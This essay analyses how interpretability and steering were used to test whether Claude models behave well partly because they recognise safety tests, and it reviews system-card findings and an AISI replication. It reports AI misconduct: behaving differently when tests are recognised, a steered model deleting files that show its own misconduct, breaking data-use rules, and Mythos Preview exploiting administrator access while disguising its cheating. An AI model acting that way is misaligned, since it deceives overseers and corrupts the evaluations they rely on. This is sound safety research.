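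When training penalises a feature or an attention pattern, a drop in that feature or pattern shows only that the penalty worked. For example, if developers penalise the toxic persona feature and its activation falls, the model may have lost the mechanism or may now represent it in another way. To tell which, they need an intervention or measure that the penalty did not target.

### Minimum evidence for each claim

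No single study is likely to include every control, and the most important ones depend on the claim.

| Claim | Minimum test | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| Support: the component contributes at one checkpoint | Ablate or patch the component on prompts not used to select it | Matched components; more than one kind of replacement; a check for compensation |
| Difference: its change accounts for a share of the behavioural change | Exchange the component between the checkpoints in both directions and report both shares | Matched components exchanged in the same way; an uncertainty range for each share; a repeat of the selection on resampled prompts |
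| Developmental: its formation caused the behaviour to appear | Compare a training run in which the component cannot form with an otherwise identical run | Other components blocked in the same way; several seeds; checks for substitutes and for damage to other abilities |

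## Attributions made about released models

Difference claims and developmental claims both require at least one earlier checkpoint, and for the largest models usually only the developers have one. They report changes during training mainly in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests and are published alongside it. One of the most detailed is the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic tries to connect an improvement in the model's behaviour with internal features that grew during training.

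Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, misbehaved less in safety tests than earlier Claude models. But as training went on, its outputs more often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Models rarely misbehave after such remarks, so part of the improvement might not carry over to real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, one of its outside testers, could not rule out that test recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

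Evaluation awareness usually means a model's recognition that it is being tested. Counting the transcripts in which the model mentions a test measures only its stated awareness. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model also recognised tests without mentioning them, and how it would behave if it didn't recognise them.

### Features that grew during post-training

Anthropic trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot. It then applied this SAE to an early post-training snapshot and to the final model, so it didn't have to match features between separate SAEs. Reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots, so the SAE probably didn't fail on any one of them, though it may still lack features that only one snapshot has.

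The team averaged each feature's activation over all tokens in several sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much this average had increased. Four of the sets were honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and finds emails it could use for blackmail. Several features related to fakery or fiction were among the ten with the largest increases. The table gives their ranks, with a dash for features outside the top ten.

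| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

On the synthetic honeypots, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase there cannot come from the model's own remarks about tests. Features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining text, and the large changes on random chat questions were mostly in features for conversation formatting, so the growth of the fakery features doesn't look like a general drift.

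But the same lists contain other candidates. On the synthetic honeypots, the feature with the second-largest increase represents refusals and cautious language, and the one with the fifth-largest represents requests for harmful instructions. The features that shrank include one for "mystical"-sounding AI personas, often harmful ones, and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these decreases as a sign that the model's alignment really improved. The ranking is therefore consistent with at least two explanations for the better behaviour and is not enough to choose between them.

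The synthetic honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. Familiarity with those scenarios may partly explain both the good behaviour on the honeypots and the growth of features that mark them as artificial.

### Steering the model away from recognising a test

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Anthropic subtracted 14 different vectors from the model's activations, one at a time and at every token. Ten were SAE features: the four in the table and six others with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the team took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

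Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in any of the three tests below. The fourth column gives the highest rate that subtracting any of the vectors produced.

| Test | Stated awareness without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
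| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the synthetic honeypots, all 14 vectors reduced stated awareness of being tested, but most raised misaligned actions to only 1–5% or left them at zero. In one scenario, the model has a chance to delete files that show its own misconduct, but it normally refuses. When the team subtracted a vector that contrasts being tested with having a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its original refusal hadn't mentioned a test, so Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that unstated awareness had contributed to it. The steered model also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for this model. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

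As a control, the team subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the 14 selected vectors. The random features reduced stated awareness less and never caused a misaligned action, whereas several of the selected vectors did. That difference is stronger evidence than the highest rate of 8–9%, because even if the two groups were no different, the most harmful of the 24 vectors would be among the 14 more than half the time.

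The control is also appropriate only for the SAE features, because Anthropic did not scale the four prompt-pair vectors to a common length. Anthropic tuned the steering strength by hand to make the effects as large as possible while keeping the text coherent.

Anthropic also steered the model during longer conversations with an automated auditor, at a lower strength. Subtracting "fake or suspicious content" or the fictional-versus-real vector increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. The steered model mostly followed harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. In one conversation, it trained a system on user data marked "do not use", while writing that this broke the rules.

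These results support the claim that the final model's good behaviour on some tests depends partly on something these vectors carry. It is less certain that this is recognition of a test. Anthropic cannot rule out that the vectors mix test awareness with a tendency to behave ethically, although it considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to ethics.

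### From the final model back to training

Anthropic goes further and infers that growth in the "fake or suspicious content" feature is "likely partially responsible for the model's decrease in misaligned behavior" over training. Its evidence is that the feature grew on honeypots and that subtracting it increases misbehaviour. This is a more cautious form of the steering argument described earlier.

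Anthropic's broader conclusion is that evaluation awareness accounts for some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over previous models. A rough estimate of how much can be made by treating Sonnet 4 as the earlier checkpoint and the highest rate with steering as the result of removing awareness. The removal share would then be 8/11 to 9/11, or 73–82%, on the synthetic honeypots, and less than 15% on research sabotage if "a few percent" means three trials out of 50. Neither is a true removal share, because Sonnet 4 is a separate model and the team tuned the steering for effect, but the estimates show that "some but not all" is consistent with very different shares.

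Comparing snapshots from the same training run gives even less basis for calculating a share of the change. On the synthetic honeypots, misaligned actions fell from slightly above zero in an earlier snapshot to zero in the final model. If the earlier rate was 2%, an 8-point increase with steering would be 400% of the change. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a 2% rate is about 1.4 points, so the change would barely be measurable.

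Anthropic repeated the steering on the earlier snapshot. This snapshot mentioned tests less often than the final model, but steering increased its misaligned actions more, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. If growing awareness were the main reason for the improvement, one would expect the final model to depend on it more. Anthropic concludes that the final model had also improved in ways unrelated to awareness. This is reasonable, since the final model behaved better than the earlier snapshot when both had their awareness inhibited. But subtracting the same amount may also remove less of a feature's effect in the final model, where the feature is more active.

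Anthropic also checked whether the four fakery features predict behaviour without any steering. It ran each of the 100 honeypots ten times, using the earlier snapshot because the final model produced too few transcripts without stated awareness. Among transcripts that did not mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, and their activations on the prompts alone were even weaker predictors. The prompt activations are the same in all ten runs of a honeypot, so they can only distinguish one scenario from another. Some scenarios may look less artificial and also be more tempting, which would produce the same correlation even if awareness had no effect.

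A more direct test would set the four features in the final model to their activations in the early snapshot on the same prompts, then count misaligned actions. Anthropic had both snapshots and a dictionary that worked on them. To get a usable estimate of the features' share of the behaviour change, the test would also need harder scenarios in which the early snapshot misbehaved often.

### Testing the steering method elsewhere

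The steering results are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it were certain that a scenario was real. A rate of 8% could be close to the true rate or a side effect of steering. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently in tests, so they knew how it behaved outside tests. Steering made the model act as if it were in real use. They had constructed the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector could not have captured the new behaviour.

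They conclude that steering could make safety evaluations more reliable. Their experiment shows that steering can reveal a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use when one exists. Whether Sonnet 4.5 has such a difference is an open question, and steering may not settle it, because a vector can also make a model misbehave when its behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests.

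The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found evidence of that problem when it repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, reports that the team included control vectors made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing. One pair differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent remarks about being in a test. These effects were about as large as those of a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

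Smith reports that the AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real influence of tests on behaviour. The AISI result casts less doubt on the ten SAE features in Sonnet 4.5, where random SAE features caused no misaligned actions, than on the four prompt-pair vectors, which Anthropic did not compare with unrelated pairs. The setups also differ in that the AISI team steered GLM-5 at all layers at once.

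### Later Claude models

Anthropic changed its training for the next large model partly because of these findings. According to its *System Card* (November 2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company removed parts of training that it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness and did not train the model on honeypot-like scenarios. It did not penalise the model for mentioning tests, so those mentions could still be used to measure evaluation awareness.

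The change seemed to work at first. In AISI's tests, an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test less than half as often as Sonnet 4.5 (12.7% compared with 26.5% without reasoning, and 17.1% compared with 36.3% with reasoning). But stated awareness rose again during training, and by the end it was similar to that of Sonnet 4.5. The final result shows that a model can reach a high level of stated awareness without honeypots in its training, although anyone who had tested only the early snapshot would probably have blamed them for Sonnet 4.5's higher rate.

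Anthropic now suspects data that taught Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind users' requests, since one possible motive is to test the model. This is only a hypothesis. Comparing the two models is similar to altering a training run, but the models differ in many ways besides the honeypots. Anthropic could test the hypothesis by branching the training run and including this data in only one branch.

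When AISI asked the early snapshot to tell tests from real use, it was also slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, by 2–3%. So a model can get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less. Anthropic had drawn a related distinction for Sonnet 4.5, suggesting that the model could recognise tests near the start of post-training and that training made this recognition more prominent. Its evidence was that the finished model, when asked, was not especially good at recognising tests compared with its predecessors. Asking the same questions of the snapshot from near the start of post-training would have tested the idea more directly.

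When Anthropic steered Opus 4.5, misbehaviour increased only slightly in a few tests. In the automated audits, random features had similar though weaker effects. On tests of sycophancy and cooperation with deceiving users, some of the awareness vectors improved behaviour, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much. Blackmail was the only misbehaviour that rose slightly with some of the selected vectors but not with random ones.

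Anthropic infers from the weaker effect that evaluation awareness is less prominent in Opus 4.5. But the effect could also be weaker because the model recognises tests just as clearly and behaves well regardless. The vectors may also have missed part of the awareness, since Anthropic steered only the middle layer. In three honeypot tests, a feature for storytelling prose was among the ten that grew most during post-training, and it ranked second in two of the tests. Anthropic considers the significance unclear but suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as stories. One of the steering vectors contrasted fiction with reality, so it may have captured some of this tendency.

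By April 2026, Anthropic was asking similar questions about other behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, includes a section on how post-training affected "transgressive actions". The card also shows why misbehaviour is hard to compare across models. In one task, Mythos Preview used administrator access to find the correct answers. It could have submitted predictions with almost no error, but it chose less accurate ones that would look less suspicious. Anthropic had not seen this pattern in earlier Claude models, but notes that those models may have found fewer opportunities to cheat.

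Suppose an earlier model finds a way to cheat in 2 of 100 tasks and cheats in one, while a later model finds a way in 20 of 100 and cheats in five. Cheating has risen from 1% to 5% of tasks, but the share of opportunities taken has fallen from half to a quarter. A researcher who looked for a feature that made the later model more willing to cheat would be explaining a change that had not happened. A better measure is the number of tasks in which a model cheats divided by the number in which it finds a way to.

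### What comparing outputs would have found

Comparing a model's internals across training takes substantial resources, and much of what this revealed about Sonnet 4.5 was already visible in the model's outputs. Anthropic studied evaluation awareness partly because the model mentioned tests increasingly often during training. On a sycophancy test, features for factual explanation had grown, but behavioural tests had already shown that the model flattered users less.

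Anthropic also used a method that compares only outputs, called logit diff amplification. At each token, it exaggerates the difference between the later model's logits and the earlier model's:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{later}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{later}} - z_{\text{earlier}})$$

Suppose the log-odds of a reply that mentions a test are −4 (a probability of about 2%) in the earlier model and −2 (about 12%) in the later one. With $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds become 0 and the probability rises to 50%, so a few samples are enough to notice a tendency that would otherwise take many.

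When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model said more often, and earlier in its replies, that a scenario was a test. The method also showed that Sonnet 4.5 had become blunter. The amplified model sometimes answered a user's factual errors with "Let me offer a reality check here". In Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a feature for blunt speech that grew substantially over training. Both methods therefore pointed to increased bluntness, though in different models.

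The internal analysis showed that the model processed honeypots differently before it had written anything. It also provided directions for the steering experiments, including those on transcripts that never mentioned a test. Internal analysis can also find changes that nobody would look for in the outputs. Early in the post-training of Opus 4.5, a feature that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful" grew substantially. It fires on formatting, on seemingly random parts of images and on parts of a sentence in which the model introduces itself as Claude. Anthropic does not explain what the feature does, and without an experiment on behaviour, its growth has no known effect.

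### Repeating the analysis from outside

To repeat the whole Sonnet 4.5 analysis, an outside team would need the weights of the final model, the weights of an early post-training snapshot, and a dictionary that works on both. It could train the dictionary itself, but Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. AISI spent its eight days with a snapshot of Opus 4.5 testing the model's behaviour, focusing on whether it would sabotage safety research.

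Public weights were enough for the AISI team to test the steering method on GLM-5. But comparing a base model with its final chat version shows only the total change over post-training, so outsiders would need several checkpoints from between the two to find out whether test-related features grew before behaviour improved.

A developer could provide some of this without sharing its weights. An outside team could specify the features, prompts, control vectors and behaviour measure in advance, and the developer could run the analysis on its stored snapshots and return all the results. The outside team would still have to trust the developer to run the analysis correctly, but the developer could not choose the vectors or the steering strength after seeing their effects.
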